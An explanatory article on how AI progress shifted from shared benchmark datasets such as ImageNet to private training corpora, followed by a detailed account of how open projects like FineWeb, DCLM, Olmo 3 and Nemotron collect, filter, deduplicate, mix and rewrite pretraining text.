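# Closed training data in frontier AI models and the decline of open benchmark datasets as drivers of progress

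## Open benchmark datasets in the 2010s and how training data became private

Training data is the material a machine-learning model learns from, such as labelled photographs, pages of text and worked solutions to problems. In the 2010s researchers mostly shared it. A student or a company could download a public benchmark dataset, train a model on its examples, and compare the model's score with everyone else's using the same scoring rule. The developers of the leading AI models of 2026, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, collect, buy or generate their own training data and publish very little of it. Public benchmarks are still used, but mostly to test finished models. People who work on AI disagree about how much of recent progress comes from these private collections, and about whether the companies should make them public.

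### How a language model learns

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training a language model. The developer assembles a very large body of text, the training corpus, and the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text from the pieces before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output) to make the true continuation slightly more probable. People don't need to label the text, because it already contains the correct next piece for each prediction.

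Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) argued in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, which introduced OpenAI's GPT-2, that predicting ordinary web text can teach a model more than style because the text contains many unintended examples of other tasks. For instance, they found pages where a writer quotes a French phrase and then gives the English. To predict such passages well, a model has to learn some translation.

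The pieces of text are called tokens, and each is a word or part of a word. A common word is usually one token, while a rare word is split into several. GPT-2 had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Developers measure the size of text corpora in tokens, and the corpora for large models now contain trillions.

Pretraining teaches a model to continue text. Developers then teach it to answer questions and complete tasks in later stages called post-training. They train it on examples of good answers, human judgments about which of two answers is better, or practice tasks scored at the end.

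Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOPs, used to train a model. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) describes a common way to count it, which multiplies the operations needed to run one example through the model by three, then by the number of examples and the number of times the model goes through them. The factor of three is used because working out the adjustments to the model takes about twice as many operations as running the example. A larger corpus therefore takes more compute even when the model stays the same size, which is one reason the contributions of data and computing power are hard to separate.

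### ImageNet and the common task

The best-known open benchmark dataset is ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted by what they show. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), its makers took their categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy, and collected candidate pictures from image search engines. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then voted on whether each picture showed the intended category. By August 2014 the collection held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories. When the organisers of the ImageNet contest checked 1,500 of its test images by hand, they found five wrong labels.

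From 2010 the same group ran a yearly contest on a subset of 1,000 categories. The version used from 2012 onward gave every team the same 1,281,167 labelled training images and 50,000 more for checking its own work. Teams then ran their models on 100,000 test images whose labels were withheld and uploaded the predictions to a server, which computed the error. The usual measure was top-5 error, the share of images for which the right label was not among the model's top five predictions.

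When two teams train on the same images and take the same test, any difference in their results must come from their methods, computing power or luck rather than their data. With 100,000 test images, luck accounts for very little. In 2014 the winner and the runner-up were less than one percentage point apart, and Russakovsky and colleagues could still show that the gap was statistically significant at the 99.9% level. Teams also explained their methods at a workshop after each contest, so rivals could build on whatever had worked when preparing for the next year.

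The winning error rates below come from Russakovsky and colleagues for the years up to 2014 and from the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) for later years.

| Year | Winning entry | Top-5 error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% |
| 2011 | XRCE | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% |

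A trained person gets about 5% of the same images wrong, and the organisers retired the classification contest once the winning error rate fell below 2.5%.

The famous jump came in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered AlexNet, a neural network with 60 million parameters that learned directly from pixel values and ran on graphics chips. Their leading rivals still relied on image features that people had designed by hand. The runner-up had an error of 26.2%, nearly ten percentage points higher than AlexNet's and about level with the previous year's winner. The rapid adoption that followed is at least as important for understanding the open arrangement. Within a year, this one university group's method had become the field's default. The 2013 contest drew 24 teams, more than the three previous years combined, and the great majority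 entered similar deep networks. By 2014 nearly everyone did.

The contest was also a small early test of whether extra data helped. AlexNet's team submitted a second version trained on additional ImageNet pictures from outside the contest set, which lowered the error from 16.4% to 15.3%. In 2014 the organisers opened a separate track for entries that used outside data. The winner of that track had an error of 11.4%, compared with 6.7% for GoogLeNet, which used only the standard images. The comparison is weak because only four teams have scores in the outside-data track, but in those years a better network reduced error more than some additional pictures did.

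In *50 Years of Data Science*, the Stanford statistician David Donoho gives a general explanation of why contests like this one speed up research. He uses the linguist Mark Liberman's term, the Common Task Framework, for a setup with a public training set, competitors who all try to predict the same thing, and a referee who keeps the test data hidden and scores entries automatically. Donoho calls the combination of this framework and a focus on prediction the "secret sauce" of machine learning.

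His account begins in the 1960s, when J.R. Pierce of Bell Labs reviewed American research on machine translation, judged the field prone to "glamor and deceit", and in effect ended its funding for decades. The field revived when researchers at IBM began to make measurable progress using the records of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both English and French. By the late 1980s DARPA, the US military's research agency, had adopted the common task to run its translation research, with a government standards institute judging the results. Automatic scoring on hidden data shows whether an appealing theory works in practice. According to Liberman, progress under these conditions usually comes from many small improvements, with error falling by a fixed percentage each year towards some floor.

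Donoho (2023), in *Data Science at the Singularity*, later widened the argument to three practices: sharing data, sharing code, and competing on a challenge with a public ranking. He considers what goes wrong when one is missing. Without a challenge, there is no agreed task, and so no score that a whole community cares about. Without shared code, as in Netflix's million-dollar contest for better film recommendations, people learn who won but cannot build on the winning program. Without shared data, competitors have a task and published methods but no common dataset on which to reproduce results. Donoho's example is clinical research, where patient records are confidential. In 2023 he thought missing data was by far the rarest of the three cases.

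When all three practices are in place, a researcher can rerun another group's experiment within minutes of hearing about it, change one thing, and post the result. This is unusual in other sciences. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025), which urges psychologists to adopt Donoho's programme, cites a large replication analysis in which 38% of the shared code was unusable and only 31% of the workflows could be reproduced.

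Donoho goes further and argues that these practices, more than deep learning itself, explain the AI progress of the 2010s. Had AlexNet never existed, he thinks, some other method would have won and attracted the same investment. This is hard to test. His evidence is that fields with common tasks advanced quickly, but those fields also received huge sums of money and much more computing power over the same years. A narrower, safer claim is that shared data made results easy to check and copy. The field did rely on a few shared datasets. Communications of the ACM's *Competition Makes Big Datasets the Winners* reports a study by Bernard Koch and colleagues of five years of machine-learning papers. Eight datasets, including ImageNet, each appeared more than 500 times, while most others appeared in fewer than ten papers.

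### Where the ImageNet gains came from

Because so many groups published both their scores and their methods, researchers could later study what had driven the scores up. One approach is to fix a score and measure how much less computing newer methods need to reach it. The ratio is called a compute multiplier, so a method that reaches the old score with half the computing has a multiplier of two. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown did this in 2020 by re-implementing 15 open-source models, and found that matching AlexNet took 44 times less computing than it originally had. They could run the experiment because the code and the dataset were both public.

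Erdil and Besiroglu wanted a fuller breakdown, with data included. They gathered results for roughly a hundred image models and fitted a formula to them:

accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

Here C is effective compute, D is effective data, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. C increases with the logarithm of training compute and with the calendar year. The year term captures how much more effective the same compute is in a typical 2020 model than in a typical 2012 one. D depends on the number of training images and the year in the same way. Because the two curves are multiplied, a shortage of either input limits accuracy no matter how much there is of the other.

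To divide the credit for improvement between an older and a newer model, Epoch AI's researchers swapped in the newer model's date, compute and data one at a time and measured how much each swap raised the predicted accuracy. Because the result depends on the order of the swaps, they averaged over all possible orders, a method from game theory called the Shapley value. They estimated that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling compute about every nine months, though the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 4 to 25 months. Epoch AI's summary of the work attributes about 45% of the overall improvement to more compute, 45% to better algorithms and 10% to more data.

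Data may matter more than the last number suggests. Erdil and Besiroglu attribute 65% of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNet-50, a later network, to algorithms, 35% to compute and none to data, because both networks trained on the same contest images. ImageNet was both the benchmark and the shared training set. For models trained on more images, the data share is 12% to 15% for the step from AlexNet to BiT-L and to the larger vision transformers, Google models that learned from a private image collection, and as high as 28% for one step between two later models. Erdil and Besiroglu also count images without grading their quality, so their formula would credit gains from cleaner labels or better-chosen pictures to algorithms.

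In a retrospective on the Stanford AI Lab blog, members of the lab's Hazy Research group recall giving talks from about 2016 arguing that models were becoming a commodity and that training data would drive progress. They write that most people in machine learning downloaded a dataset and treated it as given. The group credits most benchmark progress after 2017 to how researchers fed data to the models, for example by generating altered copies of training images. They estimate that this added about ten points of accuracy, compared with a few tenths of a point from new model designs. They give these round numbers without a derivation and call their own account biased, but it fits with what Google was finding at about the same time.

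### From JFT-300M to GPT-4

Private training data existed well before chatbots. In 2017 Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues pointed out in *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* that since 2012 chips had become faster and networks deeper, while the largest training set in common use had stayed at about a million images. They had access to JFT-300M, an internal Google collection of 300 million images in 18,291 categories, which was closely related to the data behind the company's image search. An algorithm assigned the labels without human labelling, using web signals, links between pages and user feedback. About a fifth of the labels were wrong; for example, the algorithm confused tortoises with tortoise-shell glasses.

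JFT-300M's size made up for its noise. A network trained first on JFT-300M and then on ImageNet classified 79.2% of ImageNet's validation images correctly on its first guess, compared with 77.5% for the same network trained on ImageNet alone. The gain was 1.7 points, although JFT-300M had more than 200 times as many images as ImageNet. The gain was larger on tasks such as locating objects in a scene. Across the tasks, performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data, so each tenfold increase in data improved performance by about the same amount. Sun and colleagues hoped that their results would inspire "collective efforts in building larger datasets".

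Google did not release JFT-300M, though. The textbook *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) remarks that nobody outside the company really knows what the collection contains, and that Google never published a datasheet for it. Facebook had a similar collection of 3.5 billion Instagram pictures with their hashtags. Anyone could look at those pictures in the app, but as *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021) notes, outside researchers could not scrape them. Both collections came from products with huge numbers of users, so a university could not have reproduced them even if it had known how they were made. They were exceptions in the 2010s, when the field still measured its progress on public competition datasets.

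The shift toward private training data came with text models. OpenAI trained GPT-2, released in February 2019, on WebText, a corpus it had built for the purpose. Radford and colleagues described quite fully how they built it. They collected every outgoing link on the discussion site Reddit that had earned at least three points from readers, an easily obtained sign that someone had found the page worthwhile. This gave them 45 million links. After extracting the text, removing duplicates and cleaning up, they had slightly more than eight million documents, or 40 gigabytes. They left out Wikipedia because so many test sets draw on it.

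Although OpenAI had described how it built WebText, it announced in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would withhold the dataset, the training code and the full-size model. It was concerned that people might use such a system to produce deceptive or abusive text at scale. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, and three months later it released a sample of WebText for researchers. By then two graduate students, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, were following the published description to build OpenWebText, an imitation of about the same size that anyone could download.

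GPT-2 also reduced the benchmark's role to testing. CoQA, a public test of reading comprehension, comes with more than 127,000 training examples. GPT-2 used none of them and still matched or beat three of the four reference systems that had. OpenAI also tested it on eight standard language-modelling datasets without training it on them, and it set new records on seven. ImageNet teams had needed the benchmark for training as well as testing, but OpenAI trained GPT-2 on a corpus it had built itself.

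GPT-3 followed in 2020, and OpenAI's paper about it still included a table of sources with their sizes and weights. A filtered copy of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, supplied 60% of the training mix. An enlarged WebText supplied 22%, two collections of books 8% each, and English Wikipedia 3%. The paper identified the book collections only as Books1 and Books2. OpenAI has never described their contents in detail, so readers cannot recreate the training mix from the published proportions.

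Volunteers tried to keep up with public datasets of their own. At the end of 2020 EleutherAI, a loose online collective, published The Pile, 825 gibibytes of text from 22 sources, including an extended version of OpenWebText. With images, events followed nearly the same pattern as with GPT-2. In early 2021 OpenAI presented CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned pictures, but did not release the pictures. Later that year LAION, a German non-profit organisation, released a public set of the same size, and in 2022 it released one of more than five billion image-caption pairs. LAION distributes links and captions, and users download the pictures themselves. Outsiders could thus replace a withheld corpus within a year or so when its ingredients were on the open web and its maker had described the method.

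That condition failed in 2023. In February Meta published the first Llama model with a table of its seven data sources, all publicly available: 67% Common Crawl, 15% a cleaned version of the same archive, and the rest computer code, Wikipedia, books, scientific papers, and questions and answers from the site Stack Exchange. Within two months a group of outside organisations had used the table to rebuild the mixture, which they called RedPajama. In March OpenAI released GPT-4. OpenAI acknowledged in the technical report that it had used public internet data and data licensed from other companies, but declined to describe how it had constructed the dataset, citing competition and safety. When Meta released Llama 2 in July, anyone who accepted its licence could download the weights, but Meta had replaced the list of sources with a mention of a new mix of publicly available online data totalling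 two trillion tokens. Until then, models with open weights had more or less come with open data, but from this point that was no longer the norm.

OpenAI published GPT-4's scores on many public benchmarks, including GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that it had released in 2021 with the usual separate training and test sets. GPT-4 solved 92% of the test problems. OpenAI disclosed in a note in the report that it had mixed some of the training problems into the pretraining corpus, where they made up a tiny part of a collection that nobody outside the company could inspect. Anyone can still give the model the test problems and check the 92%. But on ImageNet, a better score could be attributed to a better method or more computing power, because everyone knew what data the models had been trained on. With GPT-4, outsiders could not tell whether the score came from the method, the computing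 power or the corpus, or whether the corpus had included some of the test questions.

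## How a pretraining corpus is collected, filtered and mixed

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish how they build their pretraining corpora, but a few other organisations document theirs in enough detail for outsiders to follow each step. A group of universities and companies built DCLM, a testbed for comparing training sets. Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets, built a web corpus called FineWeb. Ai2, a non-profit research institute, released the corpus behind its Olmo 3 models in 2025, and the chipmaker Nvidia has released most of the data behind its Nemotron 3 models.

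Some evidence supports the inference that the leading companies follow the same broad steps. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) note in *The FineWeb Datasets* that the unpublished corpora behind Meta's Llama 3 and Microsoft's Phi-3 relied on a kind of quality filter that Hugging Face then rebuilt openly. Two more recent model reports, *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) and *Ruyi2 Technical Report* (2026), list nearly the same sequence of steps as the open projects. The open pipelines can't show the frontier companies' exact settings or how much further those companies have taken each step.

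### Collecting the raw material

Most open corpora begin with Common Crawl, the public web archive that supplied most of GPT-3's training text. It has collected pages since 2007 and had published about 100 snapshots of the web by mid-2024. OpenAI and Anthropic also run their own crawlers, GPTBot and ClaudeBot. Crawling at this scale takes a lot of money and expertise. The companies disclose the crawlers' names, so websites can block them, but they don't disclose which pages they have fetched or kept.

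Computer code comes mostly from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their projects. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), Nvidia added 173 billion tokens of new GitHub code, up to the end of September 2025. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes an earlier set of 428 billion tokens that Nvidia recovered from ordinary web pages containing code.

Academic papers take more work because most are PDFs. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2's crawler gathered 238 million PDFs, and 108 million remained after text recognition and several rounds of cleaning. To remove private information, one round used a model to check each document for personal details and judge whether it was the kind of document people write for publication. A conference paper could keep its authors' names and employers, but a bank statement with the same details was removed.

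Much less is public about licensed text and scanned books. In a guide for start-ups, Mueller-Freitag (2024) mentions Google's agreement to use Reddit's data and OpenAI's licence for the Associated Press news archive. Cheap text recognition has also made printed books a practical source, and outsiders learned through a lawsuit that Anthropic had bought and scanned them in bulk. The open projects probably differ most from the frontier companies at this step, because a corpus that anyone can download can't include privately licensed text.

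### The limited supply of public text

Most of the public web is poor training material. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) introduced DCLM in *DataComp-LM*. They extracted 240 trillion tokens from everything Common Crawl had gathered before 2023. Their preferred filters left 3.8 trillion, and they estimate that removing every near-duplicate would leave only about one trillion. Ai2 used looser standards and more recent snapshots, and kept about eight trillion tokens of English web text. Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 Nano, a fairly small model, on 25 trillion. To train on that many tokens, a developer has to repeat good text, accept worse text, add code and other languages, or generate more text with a model.

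OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever has said that the world has reached "peak data", and Elon Musk has claimed that AI developers have exhausted all human data. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* replies that developers have used less than 0.01% of the world's data, and that companies, governments and individuals hold the rest. OpenMined is a non-profit that campaigns for access to such data, and its estimate counts stored data of every kind, so it is a poor guide to how much useful text is left. The two positions are compatible, because the best public text can run short while private records remain mostly unused.

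Websites have also started to restrict crawlers, usually through robots.txt, a file in which a site lists unwanted crawlers and the pages they should avoid. In 2024 the Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer research group, audited the websites behind three training corpora. According to the summary in *terms.txt* (2026), robots.txt restrictions on AI crawlers covered almost none of the text in April 2023, but a year later they covered more than 5% of all tokens and more than a quarter of the tokens from the most actively maintained sites. Terms of service, which crawlers do not read, restricted 45% of C4, a widely used public corpus from Google.

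Later figures depend heavily on which sites researchers count. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) reports that 10.6% of the million most popular websites fully blocked GPTBot and 9.1% blocked ClaudeBot in August and September 2025. Some news sites blocked every major AI crawler except that of a company they had a licensing deal with. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) also included ordinary sites, covering 3.4 million sites in five European countries in October 2026. The share that opted out of AI training ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. Many owners had not made this choice themselves, as 78% of the opt-outs on the Czech list came from default settings of the companies that run the sites' software.

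Lawenda's percentages are somewhat low because he took his site lists from Common Crawl, which leaves out sites that block its crawler. In a random sample of all registered Slovak domains, he found that such lists miss about a third of the opt-outs. The bigger problem is that reputable sites opt out more often. In a study he cites, 60% of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9% of misinformation sites. A crawler that obeys these files therefore loses a small share of all websites but a much larger share of the professionally written ones.

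Not every crawler obeys these blocks. In August 2025 the network company Cloudflare documented the AI search company Perplexity fetching pages from sites that had disallowed its declared crawler. Blocks also come too late for text already copied. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) examined the sites behind an image dataset built from Common Crawl and found 353,000 robots.txt files that named Common Crawl's crawler. Its explanation is that the owners withdrew permission after Common Crawl had copied their pages. A developer with an old crawl may therefore hold text that a newcomer can no longer fetch.

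### Testing a filter by training on its output

Developers test a filter by training small models that are identical except for their training data and comparing their benchmark scores, because it is hard to tell whether a filter helps by reading the text it keeps. Penedo and colleagues trained more than 70 such models, each with 1.71 billion parameters, using two for each version of the data to reduce the effect of chance.

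DCLM turned this method into a public contest over data selection, whereas ImageNet teams shared the data and competed on methods. The contest has five sizes, from a model with 412 million parameters, which takes about 26 hours to train on one Nvidia H100 chip, to one with 6.9 billion, which takes about 7,300 hours. In the main track, everyone competing at a given size starts with the same random sample of the 240 trillion tokens and uses the same training recipe, so competitors can change only which text they select. The samples range from 469 billion tokens to 15.7 trillion. The organisers score each trained model on 53 tasks. A second track lets teams mix in outside data.

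Experiments on small models are useful only if their results carry over to larger ones. Li and colleagues compared ten datasets at several model sizes and found that scores on the smallest models correlated at 0.885 with scores on models of about seven billion parameters, rising to 0.919 for the next size up. They lacked the computing power to test larger models, so the finding is reassuring but doesn't establish whether results carry over to frontier scale.

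Small models also answer many mathematics and coding questions no better than chance. Ai2 therefore measures the probability a small model assigns to the correct answer, which can rise well before the model gets any questions right. A frontier company can run the same kind of comparison with larger models and its own private tests, but nobody outside the company knows how much this improves its data choices.

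### Extracting text and applying rules

A web page's code mixes the article with menus, advertisements and cookie notices. Common Crawl offers a plain-text version of its pages, but that version retains much of this clutter. Li and colleagues extracted the text again from the original pages with better software, which raised a small model's average score from 20.7 to 24.5 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. At the same model size, their best quality classifier later added 2.7 points. Most earlier open corpora had used Common Crawl's plain text, which may partly explain their weaker results.

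Simple rules then typically drop pages from blocklisted sites, pages in the wrong language, and pages that are very short, repetitive or full of symbols. Ai2's rules cut 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion.

The details matter even for rules this crude. C4 kept only lines that ended in a punctuation mark. Penedo and colleagues found that this rule raised scores more than any other single C4 rule but removed about 30% of the text. To find a gentler version, they computed more than 50 statistics on a good and a bad sample of web pages and picked those that differed most. This produced 16 candidate rules, and three survived testing. One removes a page if no more than 12% of its lines end in punctuation. The other two remove pages with many repeated lines or many very short ones. Together the three rules removed about 22% of the text and raised the average score by about one percentage point.

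### Removing duplicates

The same article may appear on dozens of sites, and Common Crawl visits many pages repeatedly. Exact copies are easy to find. MinHash is the usual method for finding near-copies, such as one news story under two page headers.

The method treats a document as the set of all its overlapping five-word sequences. The similarity of two documents, *s*, is the number of sequences they share divided by the number of distinct sequences across both. Comparing every pair among billions of documents would take far too long, so MinHash gives each document a short fingerprint. A hash function assigns an effectively random number to each sequence, and the smallest number in a document goes into its fingerprint. Two documents have the same smallest number when the sequence with the smallest number across both appears in each, which happens with probability *s*. Repeating this with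 many hash functions gives the list of numbers that makes up each document's fingerprint.

The program then divides the list into *b* bands of *r* numbers, and treats two documents as duplicates if they agree on every number in at least one band. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023), which describes an earlier open corpus, sets out the probability. All *r* numbers in one band agree with probability *s*^*r*, so the chance of a match in at least one band is:

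P(match) = 1 − (1 − *s*^*r*)^*b*

FineWeb uses 112 hash functions in 14 bands of 8. If two documents have a similarity of 0.8, any given band matches with probability 0.8^8, or about 0.168. The program misses the pair only if all 14 bands fail to match, which has probability 0.832^14, or about 0.076, so it catches the pair about 92% of the time. At a similarity of 0.5, any given band matches with probability about 0.004, and the chance of catching the pair is about 5%.

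| Similarity of the two documents | Chance of a match with 14 bands of 8 |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 5% |
| 0.7 | 56% |
| 0.75 | 77% |
| 0.8 | 92% |
| 0.9 | more than 99.9% |

More numbers per band make the test stricter, while more bands catch more pairs. These settings determine what counts as a copy, but where to look for copies is a separate choice. Penedo and colleagues first removed duplicates across all 96 Common Crawl snapshots at once, working back from the newest. This deleted up to 90% of the text in the oldest snapshots and left four trillion tokens. To their surprise, models trained on the result were hardly better than models trained on text that still contained the duplicates.

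FineWeb's developers found that removing duplicates across all their Common Crawl snapshots together barely improved the models trained on the data. To find out why, they trained one model on the text this procedure had kept from a 2013 snapshot and another on the text it had removed. The model trained on the removed text performed better. Much of the kept text was advertising and lists of keywords, which apparently had not been copied elsewhere. Removing duplicates within each snapshot separately left 20 trillion tokens and gave clearly better models.

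A year later, Ai2 did nearly the opposite and removed duplicates across its whole web collection, cutting it from 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion. *Olmo 3* explains that Ai2 accepted losing a useful signal, since people copy good pages more often, and planned to restore it later by showing the model the best documents several times. Both choices make sense within their own pipelines, so copying one setting from a rival without knowing the later steps could do harm.

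### Quality classifiers

The most selective step is usually a classifier, a small model that scores every remaining page for quality. Li and colleagues tried seven ways to score pages, including asking a language model whether a page was helpful and ranking pages by the number of links to them. The best was fastText, a simple program that scores a page from its words and pairs of words. They trained it to tell good examples from random web pages and kept the 10% of documents with the highest scores.

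Earlier developers, including OpenAI for GPT-3, had taken their good examples from sources such as Wikipedia and books. Li and colleagues got better results with model-written answers to instructions and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. With these examples, a seven-billion-parameter model scored 41.0 on the same average as before, compared with 37.5 using examples chosen to imitate GPT-3's. Keeping the top 20% of documents instead of the top 10% lowered the score to 38.7. They also found that human judgments of quality were of limited help in picking useful pages.

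Models of the same size were trained on the same amount of text, filtered by different classifiers. Their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of academic subjects, ranged from 35% to 44%. Guessing gives 25%, so the model trained with the best filter scored nearly twice as far above chance as the one trained with the worst.

To build FineWeb-Edu, a smaller corpus drawn from FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues had Meta's Llama 3 rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They then trained a small classifier to predict these ratings and kept pages it scored 3 or higher. This reduced 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion and raised a test model's MMLU score from 33% to 37%. The filtered corpus also had more history and education and less business, entertainment and travel. A filter tuned to exam-like benchmarks will tend to select text that resembles exams and textbooks.

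DCLM and Olmo 3 handled this last step differently but kept a similar share of the web. For Olmo 3, Ai2 used its classifier to sort pages into quality tiers, then chose among those tiers when it assembled the final mixture.

| Stage | DCLM: share of documents left | Olmo 3: web documents left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extracted pages | 100% (200 billion) | 252.6 billion |
| After rules | 19.9% | 38.8 billion (15%) |
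| After removing duplicates | 13.7% | 9.7 billion (4%) |
| After selection by quality | 1.4% | 3.15 billion (1.2%) |

The techniques in these steps are public, but frontier companies keep their settings secret, and above all the examples they use to train their classifiers to recognize good text. A comparison in *Physics of Language Models* (2026) suggests how much the choice of data matters. In Nvidia's tests, models of the same size trained on a trillion tokens averaged 53.2 on ten tasks with FineWeb-Edu, 57.0 with DCLM's corpus and 60.1 with the best part of Nvidia's own web corpus, Nemotron-CC. This seven-point spread was larger than the gain from the new model design the paper proposes. Nvidia had an interest in the result, but all three corpora are public, so others can check it.

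### Choosing the mixture

A developer next decides how much of each source to use. Ai2 first trains hundreds of tiny models, each with 30 million parameters, on different random mixtures. It then fits a formula that predicts performance on each task from the proportions, and searches for the mixture with the best predicted average. The search must account for how much text each source has, because the benefit of repeating text shrinks rapidly after a handful of repetitions. Ai2 therefore caps repetition at about seven times.

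The table shows how the training mix differs from the pool of available text. When a source's share of the mix is larger than the text available from it, text from that source appears more than once.

| Source | Tokens available | Tokens in the Olmo 3 mix | Share of mix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web pages | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 76.1% |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 13.6% |
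| GitHub code | 137 billion | 409 billion | 6.9% |
| Mathematical web pages | 34 billion | 152 billion | 2.6% |
| Papers with mathematical notation | 21 billion | 51 billion | 0.9% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.7 billion | 2.5 billion | 0.04% |

Within the web pages, the search shifted the balance towards science, mathematics and software. Ai2 then repeated higher-quality pages more often. In one example from the report, it drops the bottom 40% of pages on a topic and shows the model the top 5% seven times. In its earlier experiments, this approach had worked better than including one copy of every page above a quality cut-off. Nvidia uses a simpler rule in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), giving similar weights to sources of similar estimated quality and higher weights to better ones.

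No mixture is best for every task. Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, compared 92 models with downloadable weights and found that 15% to 25% code gave the best balance between language tasks and programming. The models differed in many other ways, so the figure is only a rough guide.

The best mixture also depends on the earlier filters. Li and colleagues added Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and similar sources to several web corpora, in the proportions Meta had published for the first Llama. The additions raised the scores of models trained on C4 by 2.2 points but lowered those of models trained on DCLM's more strictly filtered text by 1.6 points. Even if OpenAI published its proportions again, as it did for GPT-3, they would be hard to use without knowing how the text was filtered.

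### Rewriting text with a model

When good text runs short, developers have models write more of it. Most often, the models rewrite existing pages, for example as clearer articles or as questions and answers. At first Nvidia rewrote only its highest-quality web pages. For *Nemotron 3 Nano*, it applied five rewriting instructions to pages in the next quality tier down, across 110 Common Crawl snapshots, and obtained 2.1 trillion new tokens. It also translated pages from nine languages into English and converted Python programs into C++. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), Nvidia translated English web pages into Indian languages, where natural text is scarcer.

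Rewriting text can cause filters to misjudge its quality. After training had begun, Nvidia noticed that its classifiers were giving high scores to translated small talk and advertisements, so it removed another 10.6% of the translated collection before releasing it.

Developers disagree about how good rewritten text is. Ai2 tested Nvidia's rewritten web pages for use late in training and kept only the question-and-answer version, because the other four did worse than natural text. The two developers' different needs may explain part of the disagreement. Nvidia needed 25 trillion tokens, while Ai2 needed only 100 billion for a final phase of training and could reject all but the best natural pages.

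Rewritten text can also carry legal conditions from the model that wrote it. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on an Italian model, notes that anyone who distributes a model trained on one of Nvidia's synthetic collections must follow the licences of Qwen and DeepSeek, the Chinese models that Nvidia used to write the collection. Frontier companies can avoid this by using their own models. They rarely disclose how much of their pretraining text is synthetic, or how they produce it.

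### Saving the best data for last

Developers now usually divide pretraining into phases. Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 Ultra on 15 trillion tokens chosen for variety and then on five trillion chosen for quality. Web text, including rewritten pages, fell from about 49% of the mix in the first phase to about 38% in the second. Ai2 used a much shorter final phase of 100 billion tokens, after nearly six trillion. A few billion tokens of excellent mathematics would have little effect spread across trillions of tokens of web text, but they can make up a substantial part of a short final phase.

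A short phase also takes little compute to experiment with. To test a candidate dataset, Ai2 usually continues training a partly trained model on five billion tokens from the dataset mixed with five billion tokens of web text. It then compares the result with that of training on ten billion tokens of web text alone. Ai2 used 80 such runs to test 25 mathematics sources, and kept five of the sources. More than half of the final-phase mixture was synthetic, including practice problems, worked solutions and records of models reasoning step by step.

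Many of these practice problems come from earlier open benchmarks. Ai2 took the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a public set of competition questions, and had a model write 100 similar problems for each. Adding these to a test run raised the MATH score by 13.2 points. Nvidia did the same with the training questions of many public datasets, and in a test run the model's score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 30.8 to 41.9. Nvidia says it did not use the test questions, and Ai2 removed overlaps with its tests from the final mixture. The gains are still hard to interpret, because a model that has practised thousands of questions in the style of a benchmark may have learned the subject, the style of the questions, or both. Ai2's practice questions are public, so anyone can examine them to try to find out, which isn't possible with a closed corpus.

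### What it costs to find a good recipe and to copy one

Penedo and colleagues estimate that their experiments used about 80,000 hours on H100 chips. The resulting settings would fit on one page: 14 bands of 8 hashes, duplicates removed within each snapshot, and three extra rules with their thresholds. Li and colleagues ran 416 baseline experiments before settling on one classifier and a 10% cut-off. A rival who reads the results can skip the failed attempts, which account for most of the cost.

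Other developers have reused published settings and datasets. Ai2 used FineWeb's deduplication settings for its PDFs, and *MoganBert-TR* (2026) used the same 14 bands of 8 for a Turkish corpus. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), Olmo 2 took its web pages directly from DCLM's filtered top 10%. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) used Nvidia's released web data, which was already sorted by quality, so it didn't need its own classifier. It repeated the best tiers and left out the medium one.

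A dataset made by rewriting text with a language model can sometimes be reproduced from the published instruction. Ai2 wanted to use SwallowMath, a collection of mathematical web pages that other researchers had rewritten with Meta's Llama models, but Llama's licence was an obstacle. Ai2 instead ran the same rewriting instruction through Qwen3, which produced 5.6 billion tokens. In Ai2's tests, the copy raised the MATH score by 18.5 points, compared with 16.0 for the original, although the copy also supplied more text.

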